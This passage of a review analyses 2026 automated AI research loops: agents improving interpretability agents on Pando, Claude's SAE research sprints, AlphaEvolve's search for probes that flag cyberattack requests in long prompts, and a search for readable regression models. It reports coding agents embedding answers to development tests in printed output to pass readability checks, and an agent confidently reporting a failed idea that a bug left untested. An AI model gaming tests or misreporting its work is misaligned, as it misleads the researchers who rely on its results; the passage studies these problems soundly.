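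The agent then builds its candidate rules. The highest accepted mpg is 30 and the lowest rejected is 35, so it uses the halfway point to form the rule "mpg at most 32", which fits all ten examples. The best rules for year, price and horsepower fit 80%, 70% and 60% of the examples, respectively. GPT-5.1 adopts the fuel-economy rule unchanged. GPT-4.1 then applies it to the 90 other cars, answering yes for cars such as a Toyota with 25 mpg, and matches the model on 97% of them. The ten examples show only that the true threshold is between 30 and 35, so cars in that range may account for the few errors.

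The model's stated reasons add almost nothing, although the prompt presents them as its own reasoning. For the rejected car with 35 mpg, the reason is "no, because the mpg is 35". Fuel economy scored more than 1.5 times as high as horsepower on that car, so under the guided-prefill rule the agent supplied "the mpg" and the model only filled in the number. For the accepted car with 30 mpg, no field scored far enough above the others, and the model added nothing after "yes, because". For the car with 25 mpg, price scored highest, and the result was "yes, because the price is $61,135". That reason is false because the rule for accepting cars ignores price.

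The second model is harder. Its rule uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but GPT-5.1 concludes that the model accepts white cars with front-wheel drive. Accuracy is 75%. GPT-5.1 leaves out horsepower even though horsepower's average score of 12.39 is second only to drivetrain's 14.15. Zhong and colleagues attribute the omission to the "start simple" instruction, which let GPT-5.1 stop at a two-field rule that explained most of the examples. The instruction raised average accuracy by 0.6 points but apparently hurt in this case.

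The candidate rules were also less useful. None covered drivetrain, the field with the highest score, and the best ones fit only 80% of the examples. A one-field rule can be the whole answer when the planted rule has depth 1, but when several fields interact, GPT-5.1 has to work out the combination itself.

### Final scores

The table compares the final agent with the two hand-designed gradient methods, in percent. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy extend about 2 to 4 points either side, so they overlap for most of the accuracy gains.

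| Models | Measure | Gradient | RelP | Final agent | Gain over RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchase, no explanations | Accuracy | 76.8 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 2.0 |
| | Field F1 | 72.6 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 4.9 |
| Films and safety policy, no explanations | Accuracy | 78.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| | Field F1 | 74.1 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 3.0 |
| All three scenarios, misleading explanations | Accuracy | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 0.8 |
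| | Field F1 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 1.9 |

Zhong and colleagues summarise the gains over RelP as 1 to 2 points of accuracy and 3 to 5 points of field F1. The F1 range fits the first two groups, but the gain on models with misleading explanations is only 1.9 points. The accuracy and F1 gains are both largest in the scenario that Claude Code worked on and smallest on the models with misleading explanations. Tuning to the development models would produce that pattern, but differences this small could also arise by chance.

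They also describe the gain from RelP to the final agent as comparable to the gain from the plain gradient to RelP. On car-purchase models, the final agent's gain over RelP is about half as large, at 2.0 accuracy points compared with 3.9. In the other two scenarios it is larger, at 1.4 points compared with 0.8. On models with misleading explanations, the two gains are about the same size.

The benchmark's website shows a smaller lead for the search's agent over RelP than the paper does. On the website's chart, the agent scores 82.3% and RelP 81.7% for models without explanations, a gap of 0.6 points. Pooling the paper's results over the same three scenarios gives 81.3% and 79.7%, a gap of 1.6 points. The chart's baselines match the paper's if the ten labelled examples are counted as correct predictions, but on that basis the final agent should score 83.2%. The agent's two scores may come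 from different runs or versions. In their recap, Zhong and colleagues describe the loop's result as very similar to plain RelP, which fits the smaller gap better.

### Does the 82.7% include models from the search?

The car-purchase score counts accuracy only on the 90 inputs whose answers the agent hasn't seen, so it is held out in that sense. But the search may have used the same models to choose the final version, and that matters more in deciding whether a search result is held out.

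Zhong and colleagues label this group "in-distribution" and don't say whether it excludes the 40 calibration models. The RelP and gradient scores in that row match those for the benchmark's main set of 80 car-purchase models without explanations. The calibration and holdout sets together contain 106 models, so at least 26 must come from outside the main set. These could have come from two other sets of 80 such models that the researchers trained, one on a fixed sentence format and the other on a plain list of fields and values.

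One detail suggests that the calibration models came from the fixed-sentence group. In describing the bug fix, the researchers say that the calibration set uses the "natural" format, which is their name for that extra group. But the main models also received their test inputs as natural sentences, so the word could refer to either group. The early scores are weak evidence for the main models. Claude Code's agent had presumably reached about 79.5% after its second improvement and still hadn't beaten RelP on the calibration set. RelP averages 80.7% on the main models and only 76.4% on the fixed-sentence ones, so this result is more likely if the calibration models came from the main set. However, a group of 40 models could easily differ from the average by that much.

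If the sets overlap, up to half of the 80 models behind the 82.7% could have been used to select the agent. The 66-model holdout set would avoid this problem, but the paper reports neither run's score on it. The cleanest published evidence is therefore the result on films and safety policy, where the final agent leads RelP by 1.4 points of accuracy and 3.0 points of field F1. The researchers say they checked these scenarios after each improvement, but Claude Code developed its versions only on car-purchase models.

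### How modest the gains are

"Only modest gains" fairly describes the accuracy scores, but not what the gains consist of. There are good reasons to think even these scores overstate the improvement in interpretability.

The comparison between RelP and the final agent is uneven. Besides the examples, the RelP baseline gives GPT-5.1 only attribution scores, while the final agent also gives it the model's stated reasons. A fairer baseline would have combined RelP with prefilled explanations. Still, the agent's advantage seems smaller than it sounds. Claude Code's agent had both kinds of evidence after five minutes, but nearly four hours passed before a version beat RelP alone on the calibration set. In the printed examples, many of the stated reasons merely repeat the field with the highest attribution score. The stated reasons could even do harm on models whose explanations are misleading.

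The difference in prompts seems more serious. GPT-5.1 received the five-step instructions, including the order to check every example, only in the search. The same instructions might have helped it use RelP's scores, or even the ten examples alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the prompt rather than from the agent's evidence about the model. The easiest way to check would be to run the RelP baseline with the new prompt.

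The candidate rules also benefit from how the benchmark was built, because its planted decision trees are made of thresholds on single fields. The tree search without a language model has the same advantage, and the final agent beats it by only 1.0 point on models with misleading explanations.

Only the first change that Claude Code kept replaced one white-box measurement with another, and people had already designed the replacement, RelP, and added it to the benchmark. Gradient-guided prefill changed the question put to the model. The other changes rearranged the evidence, processed the same examples further or told GPT-5.1 how to reason. These changes can make a tool more useful, but they reveal little new about the model.

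In their recap, Zhong and colleagues take the small gains as mild evidence that substantial progress on Pando would reflect better methods rather than prompt tuning. This inference is reasonable for accuracy but less convincing for field F1, which rose by 4.9 points on car-purchase models, mostly through changes to prompts and presentation.

However, the gains carried over to scenarios with entirely different fields, so Claude Code had not just learned which features of a car tend to matter. The improvement in field F1 on car-purchase models is also not trivial. It closes about a quarter of the gap between RelP and a perfect score, compared with about a tenth for accuracy.

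The search was also limited because the agent was not allowed to choose its ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues name choosing inputs as a natural next step, especially for deeper rules. Claude Code's proposal to alter field values, which was forbidden, would have been a step toward this. A search that could choose its inputs might have gained much more, though a fair test would have to give RelP the same freedom.

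The search was a single run of one research agent. Another run might have found a better signal or stalled before reaching the candidate rules. No second automated search on Pando appears to have followed, so there is nothing yet to compare this run with. In April 2026, Zhong and colleagues' code repository had no leaderboard, and its list of agents did not include the search's final agent.

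## Searching for better sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

On Pando, SAE features added nothing to the ten labelled examples, and Claude Code's search found no way to make them useful. A research loop can also try to improve the SAE itself. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes such a search by Claude Opus 4.6. In about two days, the search raised its main score from 0.88 to 0.97, a much clearer gain than the search on Pando produced. But the data was synthetic, and the changes have not yet shown a clear benefit on real language models.

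### A model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from features they had defined themselves. Their standard model has 16,384 features in a space of only 768 dimensions, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each activation $a$ is a sum of the active features plus a fixed offset $b$:

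$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is how strongly the feature fires. About 34 features are active at a time.

The synthetic data imitates several properties that researchers expect in a language model. A few features fire often and most fire rarely, at rates ranging from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, which represent hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and two features with the same parent never fire together. The data also includes random correlations between features.

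The SAE has 4,096 units, or latents, a quarter of the number of true features. This mismatch is deliberate, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than there are features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the synthetic data satisfies this assumption by construction, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. But a design that does well on it could still fail on a language model, whose features may be arranged differently.

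### The two scores

F1 measures whether latents fire when they should. The benchmark pairs each latent with the true feature whose direction is most similar. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's active samples on which the latent fires. F1 is again their harmonic mean, averaged over all latents. (It is unrelated to Pando's field F1, which scores the fields named in a rule.)

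The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs $M$ that give the highest total similarity. With $w_j$ as the direction of latent $j$, also of length 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \left| w_j^{\top} d_i \right|$$

The two scores partly check each other. Several latents can match the same feature in the F1 calculation, so an SAE could get a high F1 while covering relatively few features. MCC avoids this problem because each feature can be matched only once.

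Before the automated search, the best design was the Matryoshka SAE, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes, which unlike SAEs were trained on the correct labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974.

### Two days of research sprints

Chanin ran Claude Code in a loop on a server, each time with the same short prompt to follow the instructions in a task file. In each "research sprint", the agent came up with an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The agent worked mostly on its own, but Chanin sometimes added ideas to the file or removed them.

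By the first morning, F1 had reached 0.95. After another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97, level with the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

The MCC gain is larger than it looks because an SAE this narrow cannot reach an MCC of 1. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that have no latent of their own into the existing latents. To estimate the limit, Chanin trained a decoder of the same width on the true feature activations, as if the encoder were perfect, and got an MCC of about 0.87. The search therefore closed about two thirds of the gap to that limit. He had expected the mixing to limit F1 too, but it apparently didn't.

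Random variation is unlikely to explain a nine-point gain in F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design with five random seeds, and for most designs the spread was too small to see on their graphs. Random variation could still explain the smallest improvements, and Chanin agreed with a commenter that much of what such loops find is noise, probably including some of his own results.

### What changed, and whose ideas they were

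The final SAE combines five changes.

| Change | Origin | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the number of active latents during training | An option in Chanin's code, which the agent tried unprompted | Not given |
| Block gradients between inner Matryoshka levels | An option in Chanin's code, which he also suggested | Not given |
| LISTA encoder | The agent, from a 2010 paper | A few percentage points |
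| TERM loss | The agent, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts | Very minor |
| Sort latents by how often they fire | Chanin | Not given |

The first change concerns BatchTopK, the rule that determines which latents fire. It keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. The agent started training with a higher $k$ and lowered it steadily to the target. Anthropic recommends something similar for another type of SAE, and a commenter pointed out that the Llama Scope project had already lowered $k$ in this way.

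The second change affects how a Matryoshka SAE trains. The SAE reconstructs the input several times, for example with its first 128 latents, then its first 512, its first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. Normally, the first 128 latents take part in every reconstruction and receive a gradient from each. With the agent's setting, they receive no gradient from the 512- and 2,048-latent reconstructions but still receive one from the full reconstruction.

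Chanin's own idea was to reorder the latents during training. The Matryoshka levels push the most common features into the earliest latents, so a later latent that learns a common feature normally has to unlearn it. Sorting the latents by how often they fire moves that latent forward instead. Latents that have stopped firing move to the outermost level, where they are easier to revive.

TERM changes how the training losses are averaged. If $\ell_n$ is the loss on sample $n$ of a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

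$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_n}\right)$$

The exponential gives more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly. For small $t$, the result is close to the ordinary average plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. The agent used a $t$ of about 0.002, so the minor effect is not surprising. The paper the agent drew on did not propose the loss as a general improvement for SAEs.

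Two of the five ideas therefore came from the agent, and only LISTA seems to have mattered much. Chanin doubted that the agent would have thought of many of the others without his hints or his code. But he did not publish scores with each change removed in turn, so we cannot tell how much of the nine-point gain came from the agent's own ideas.

### The LISTA encoder

An ordinary SAE encoder makes one pass, in which it multiplies the input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and keeps the largest results. Classical sparse coding addresses the same problem but adjusts its answer for each input over many steps. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the SAE's single pass as trading some precision for speed.

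One of the classical methods is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Given a matrix $D$ whose columns are the feature directions, it repeats the update

$$h^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda}\left(h^{(t)} + \eta D^{\top}\left(a - D h^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

The inner bracket is the residual, the part of the input that the current answer $h^{(t)}$ does not explain. ISTA compares the residual with every feature direction and updates each activation with step size $\eta$. The function $S$ then shrinks the activations towards zero and sets the small ones to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the answer sparser. Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA (LISTA, 2010) replaces the fixed matrices with learned ones. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), LISTA needs 10 to 20 steps to match the quality that accelerated ISTA reaches in more than 100.

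The agent turned this into an SAE encoder with a single refinement step. The first pass is that of a normal BatchTopK SAE, with encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, decoder weights $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and their biases:

$$u^{(0)} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad f^{(0)} = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\left(u^{(0)}\right)$$

The refinement step then computes the residual $r$, passes it through the same encoder weights, adds 0.3 of the result to the original scores and selects the latents again:

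$$r = a - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - W_{\mathrm{dec}} f^{(0)}, \qquad f^{(1)} = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\left(u^{(0)} + 0.3\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,r\right)$$

To see why this can help, suppose that only feature A is present, at strength 5, and that feature B's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with A's. An encoder that only measures the input along each direction gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 1.5, although B is absent. If both latents fire, the reconstruction contains an extra 1.5 in B's direction. The correction lowers B's score by 0.45, or 30%, and A's by 0.135, or under 3%, so B is more likely to miss the cutoff on the second selection.

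There is a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder that reads each latent from one weighted sum of the input generally cannot compute the exact probability that a feature is present when features overlap. The proof assumes that features fire independently, which SynthSAEBench's features don't. The result also suggests that F1 can exceed 0.97, which Chanin called a ceiling, because a logistic-regression probe also relies on a single weighted sum.

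F1 and MCC fell when Chanin and the agent tried more than three refinement steps, a learned step size or separate weights for each step, even though the SAE then explained more of the variance in its input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. Those SAEs had the best reconstructions on the benchmark but poor F1 and MCC. As the researchers increased the overlap between features, the reconstructions got better and the other two scores got worse. A more flexible encoder can evidently use chance overlaps to reproduce the input without finding the features behind it.

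Part of the decline may simply come from how the extra refinement steps were implemented. In Chanin's published pseudo-code, the second step subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous residual, whereas ISTA subtracts it from the original input. The two methods match for one step but differ after that. If the experiments used the same code, the extra steps were not a fair test of longer refinement.

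The agent found the 2010 LISTA paper, which Chanin had not known of, adapted its method and built a Matryoshka version without being asked. Chanin thought the idea would probably be obvious to an expert in both SAEs and classical dictionary learning. In a comment on his post, another interpretability researcher noted that people in the field were familiar with such algorithms by 2024 and that his own team had used one. The agent therefore contributed a combination that Chanin would not have tried, more than a new principle.

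### A second run with a different answer

Bussmann, who helped develop BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, replied that he had given a group of Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. They found a different method, leave-one-out refinement, and reached an F1 of 0.989.

The method checks each active latent after the SAE has encoded an input. With $r$ again as the residual, $w_j$ as the latent's decoder direction and $f_j$ as its activation, the check computes

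$$p_j = w_j^{\top} r + f_j \lVert w_j \rVert^2 = w_j^{\top}\left(r + f_j w_j\right)$$

The bracket on the right is what the residual would be without latent $j$. If that residual points strongly in the latent's direction, $p_j$ is large and the latent is needed. If $p_j$ falls below a threshold, the other latents already explain that part of the input, so the method sets latent $j$ to zero. This removes about a third of the active latents in one pass, without further training.

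Both searches arrived at methods that use the residual to correct the encoder's first guess, which suggests that relying on the first guess is a real weakness of ordinary SAEs on the benchmark. The 0.989 result has weaker evidence than Chanin's because it comes from a short comment and a report that Claude wrote. Bussmann's comment also gives no MCC. Leave-one-out refinement changes only which latents fire, so it cannot improve the directions an SAE has already learned.

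### What the agent got wrong

In one of Chanin's sprints, a bug kept the new code from testing anything, but the agent confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. The agent found the bug and repeated the sprint only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

An error of this kind is easy to miss in a research loop because the improvement it hides is recorded as another failed idea. Bugs that raise the score are more noticeable, since the change is kept and later experiments build on it. Chanin did not publish his agent's list of failed ideas, so readers can't tell how many failed because of bugs.

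The agent also kept building on whatever had worked first, and Chanin had to push it to try something different. He suspected that reading its earlier reports narrowed its ideas, and suggested hiding them or generating ideas in a separate session. This would go against the usual practice of having the agent read its full research log at the start so that it doesn't repeat failed experiments.

### Transfer to language models

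All of the search's scores come from one synthetic model. The benchmark can generate unlimited new samples, so the SAE was unlikely to memorise its data, but the features, their hierarchy and their correlations stayed the same. Chanin suspected that the agent had tuned its SAE design too closely to that model, and planned to test the design on synthetic models with different properties.

He also tried the changes on language models, using a collection of tests called SAEBench. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at the step size of 0.3, which had worked best on synthetic data. At smaller step sizes, he couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. He thought sorting by frequency was almost certainly an improvement but hadn't been able to prove it, partly because properly testing even one change was too expensive for him.

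Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later showed that SAEBench was poorly suited to this job. He trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four designs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to latent quality. On many of the other metrics, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs.

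Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), had problems beyond noise. Both measure how switching off selected latents affects simple classifiers. In some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. On synthetic data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. These two tests had sometimes given conflicting results when Chanin tried the agent's changes. Given the tests' flaws, his inconclusive results are weak evidence about whether those changes help. The failure at a step size of 0.3 is harder to dismiss, since that setting appeared to break the SAE altogether.

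Other researchers have since tested the broader idea of refining an SAE's initial encoding. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that relying less on a single encoding pass reduced several known SAE faults, such as latents that never fire. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found no consistent gain from replacing a trained SAE's encoder with an iterative one while keeping the dictionary of directions fixed. That finding is more relevant to leave-one-out refinement, which also keeps the dictionary fixed, than to the LISTA encoder, which is trained together with the dictionary.

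The strongest positive result on a language model comes from Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It identifies the active latents through repeated steps in which overlapping latents suppress one another, and its learning rule compensates for how rarely some features appear. They compared it with other SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using all three non-reconstruction measures that had held up in Chanin's audit. Two measure the accuracy of a classifier limited to one latent or to five, averaged over 113 tasks. The third, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others. The methods differed less with five latents than with one. The table gives the single-latent and RAVEL results for SAEs with 524,288 latents, all trained on 50 million tokens.

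| Method | Single-latent accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE on each test | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Iterative method with a standard learning rule | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's lead in accuracy is small, but it is several times the variation between training runs. The last row matters more for judging the agent's idea, because that method also refines its answer over many steps yet did worse than the ordinary SAEs. Iteration alone therefore doesn't explain BeFOND's success. The two iterative methods differ in more than their learning rules, but the result fits the view that learning good directions is at least as hard as detecting them.

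BeFOND also does not test what the agent built. Vafaii and colleagues left the LISTA encoder out of their main comparisons, and they designed BeFOND from theory, with AI tools as assistants, rather than through an automated search. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful test of the agent's full set of changes on a language model.

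## Searches for probes and readable regression models, scored on held-out tests

The winners of the searches on Pando and on synthetic activations might not do as well on fresh data. Two other method searches from 2026 ended with a separate, held-out test. In January, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a search for better activation probes. In May, *Agentic-imodels*, by Singh, Tan and colleagues, reported a Microsoft Research search for regression models whose printed form a language model can understand.

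Part of the gain remained on held-out tests in both cases, but neither search explains how an existing network works. A better probe detects something in a network's activations without showing how the network uses it. The regression models are new models built to be readable.

### Hand-designed probes for long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes read Gemini's activations and decide whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. They are cheap because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The simplest design is a linear probe, which multiplies each token's activation $a_j$ by learned weights $w$, adds a bias $b$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

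$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w^{\top}a_j + b\right)$$

The probe flags the prompt if $z$ is above a threshold. This works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt, because the average dilutes it.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh more heavily. In Google DeepMind's version, a small network first converts each activation into a vector $y_j$. One learned vector, $q$, then sets the token's weight, and another, $v$, sets its score:

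$$z = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}y_j}\, v^{\top}y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}y_j}}$$

A probe can have several such "heads" and add their outputs. But long prompts can dilute attention too. Suppose an attack is 100 tokens long and each of its tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (a difference of 5 in the exponent). The attack gets 94% of the total weight if the prompt has 900 other tokens, but 1.6% if it has 900,000.

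The MultiMax probe avoids dilution by taking each head's highest score instead of an average:

$$z = \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^{\top}y_j$$

As *Speculative Probing* (2026) explains, a single salient token can then trigger a head no matter how much irrelevant text surrounds it. The drawback is that a long harmless prompt contains many tokens that could score highly by accident.

The rolling-means probe takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, but the window excludes distant text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the probe as combining the local focus of a sliding window with attention weighting of the tokens inside it.

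### What AlphaEvolve searched for

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. It starts from one program, scores each new version automatically and shows the model the best versions as examples for the next round. Unlike the loops that edit only the best program so far, it can draw on several good programs at once.

The researchers started the search with a plain attention probe and let it generate and evaluate about 2,500 architectures. Each one trained only on short prompts, but its score also counted errors on long ones. The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, so a probe could not make up for one weakness by doing well elsewhere. False alarms on ordinary short prompts had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, because real attacks are rare and a monitor that often flags harmless requests is useless.

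Early in the run, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax, which the researchers had not given it, and added a learned weight for each head. The final program is more elaborate. If $h_t$ is the processed activation at token $t$, it computes

$$V_t = (W_p h_t)\odot \mathrm{softplus}(W_g h_t), \qquad z = w^{\top}\left[\max_t V_t,\; -\min_t V_t\right]$$

The second factor in $V_t$ is a gate that can shrink or amplify each score. The probe then keeps both the highest and lowest values of each score, so it can also detect a token that strongly suggests the prompt is harmless. Two penalties during training keep the weights small and the heads different from one another.

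Late in the run, programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers attribute this to one of their prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

### A tie with the best hand-designed probe

For the final comparison, the researchers retrained both AlphaEvolve probes on the same data as the hand-designed ones. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error and scored it on separate test sets, which included long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because their requests also appeared in the training data.

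The test error in the table is a weighted average over nine kinds of prompt, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks. All figures are in percent.

| Classifier | Test error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 5.35 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
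| AlphaEvolve, early | 2.87 | 7.79 | 1.11 |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 2.53 | 4.76 | 1.72 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04 | 6.06 | 0.7 |

The search started from an attention probe and cut its error from 3.53% to 2.53%, mostly by catching attacks in long prompts. However, the hand-designed rolling-means probe does about as well as the improved probe.

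To compare designs, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 training runs, picked each design's best run on validation and checked which design had the lower test error. AlphaEvolve's final probe beat the linear probe in every sample and the attention probe in more than 96% of them. The rolling-means probe beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of samples, which is close to chance, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

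These comparisons account for random variation in training but not for the size of the test sets, some of which seem to be small. All but one of the miss rates on long attacks match a whole number of misses out of 231. If that is the number of prompts, AlphaEvolve's probe missed 11 and the rolling-means probe missed 7. The exception is the attention probe trained on long prompts, whose miss rate fits a larger set of 1,718, so its result may not be strictly comparable with the others. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much, which is the main argument for the new designs.

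The language models are another strong baseline. In the researchers' results table, a variant of the rolling-means probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the researchers write that this variant outperforms all the language models. The probes' advantage over the language models is lower cost rather than better accuracy.

### How far the probe gains extend

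The researchers report that the AlphaEvolve run closed about half of the test-error gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, but in the final table the improvement closes 28% of it. They acknowledge the shortfall and attribute part of the early progress to "climbing randomness". The final comparison also used a different error metric and training mix, because the team ran AlphaEvolve before settling on them.

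The size of the search's gain, and even whether there is one, depends on how heavily that metric weights missed attacks. The researchers had earlier given missed attacks a fifth of their later weight, and changed this because the resulting probes missed too many. Under the earlier weights, AlphaEvolve's final probe has an error of 0.96%, slightly worse than the 0.94% of the attention probe it started from. The rolling-means probe has an error of 0.88%. The change was sensible, because the attention probe does well under the earlier weights even though it misses 92% of long attacks.

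A second test used a different model, Gemma-2 9B, and public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. The training and test data were alike, with no shift from short prompts to long ones. The final AlphaEvolve probe had a median AUROC of 0.9833 across the datasets, and the attention probe had 0.9834. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for Pando's field scores.) The searched architecture performed about as well as the attention probe on the new data but no longer beat it. AlphaEvolve seems to have found a fix for long prompts rather than a generally better probe.

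This second test also raises doubts about the linear baseline. The researchers' linear probe had a median of 0.8145, while a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, reached 0.9513. They explain that they had tuned the training settings for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The cyberattack results don't include a separately tuned logistic regression, so some of the large gap between the linear probe and the others may come from poor training. Better training would not solve the dilution problem, though, and the attention probe is a fairer baseline in any case.

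Other comparisons of the two designs gave mixed results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), an attention probe for high-stakes conversations scored slightly higher than a mean-pooled linear probe on familiar data (0.996 vs. 0.993) but slightly lower on a new dataset (0.755 vs. 0.774). The two designs also scored similarly in the ordinary same-model tests of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

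By contrast, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a question 88% of the time, and a linear probe 32%. Both probes had the same training settings, so tuning may matter there too. A gain over a linear probe is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has tuned the linear probe properly and tested it on the same task.

It is also slightly uncertain whether the test data was fully held out. The researchers say they usually run a small search, look at held-out metrics, work out why those lagged behind the optimised score, and then run a larger search. If those metrics included results on the final test sets, the researchers had learned something from the test data even though AlphaEvolve hadn't.

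### Two scores for a regression model

Singh and colleagues searched for regression models, which predict a number, such as a house price, from several input features in a table of data. They wanted a model that predicts well and that a language model can understand from its printed text alone, since agents now do much of the reading in data analysis.

The research agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In each turn of the loop, the agent wrote a new kind of regression model, including the code that prints it, and received two scores.

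The first score was each model's average rank by prediction error across 65 public datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 features. The error measure was root-mean-square error, which reflects the typical size of a mistake. Averaging ranks keeps a few datasets with large numbers from dominating the score, but it hides whether a model won by a little or a lot.

The second score, readability, was the share of 43 development tests that GPT-4o passed. In each test, the new kind of model was fitted to data with a known structure, and GPT-4o answered a question about the printed result. For example, it might have to identify which feature mattered most, predict the model's output for a given input, work out how far the output would move if a feature changed, or find an input that would produce a certain output.

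The 16 baselines ranged from ordinary least squares, which prints one linear equation, to models that predict better but are harder to read. The harder-to-read models include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves together, and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables.

### What survived on new tests and datasets

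After the search, Singh and colleagues evaluated the models on 157 new readability tests, which covered the same six kinds of question with different data and wording. They also tested how well the 103 models from one Claude run predicted outcomes on 16 datasets that the search had not used.

The evolved models still offered the best combinations of prediction and readability. SmartAdditive passed 69% of the new tests, compared with 49% for the EBM, and remained competitive on prediction. HingeGAM, at the more readable end of the range, passed 78%. These two models stand out partly because of their results on the new tests, so their percentages may be slightly too high. Prediction rankings also held up reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.78 between ranks on the old and new datasets across 41 models.

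Pass rates on the development tests and the new tests aren't directly comparable because the questions differ in difficulty. GPT-4o passed 87% of the time on a development test that asked for features with negligible effect, but only 7% of the time on new tests that asked for the single feature with no effect. On tests with a sine-wave pattern, its pass rate was 46% in development and 89% on the new tests. Comparing results with baselines on the same new tests is more informative.

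Some models' readability scores fell sharply on the held-out tests. The agents that wrote these models had put answers to the development tests into the printed text, so GPT-4o could pass those tests without interpreting the model. This was most common with Codex at its highest effort setting. Among the remaining models, development and held-out readability scores had a correlation of 0.65. Leaving out the models whose scores dropped most makes this correlation somewhat higher, but someone choosing a model could also exclude them after reading their printed text.

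Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the development questions from the agent, which would prevent this kind of cheating. Telling agents that a held-out test exists is simpler and may also help. In the Quran-alignment experiments of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, literal memorisation disappeared once the instructions included a paragraph disclosing the test.

### A language model as the reader

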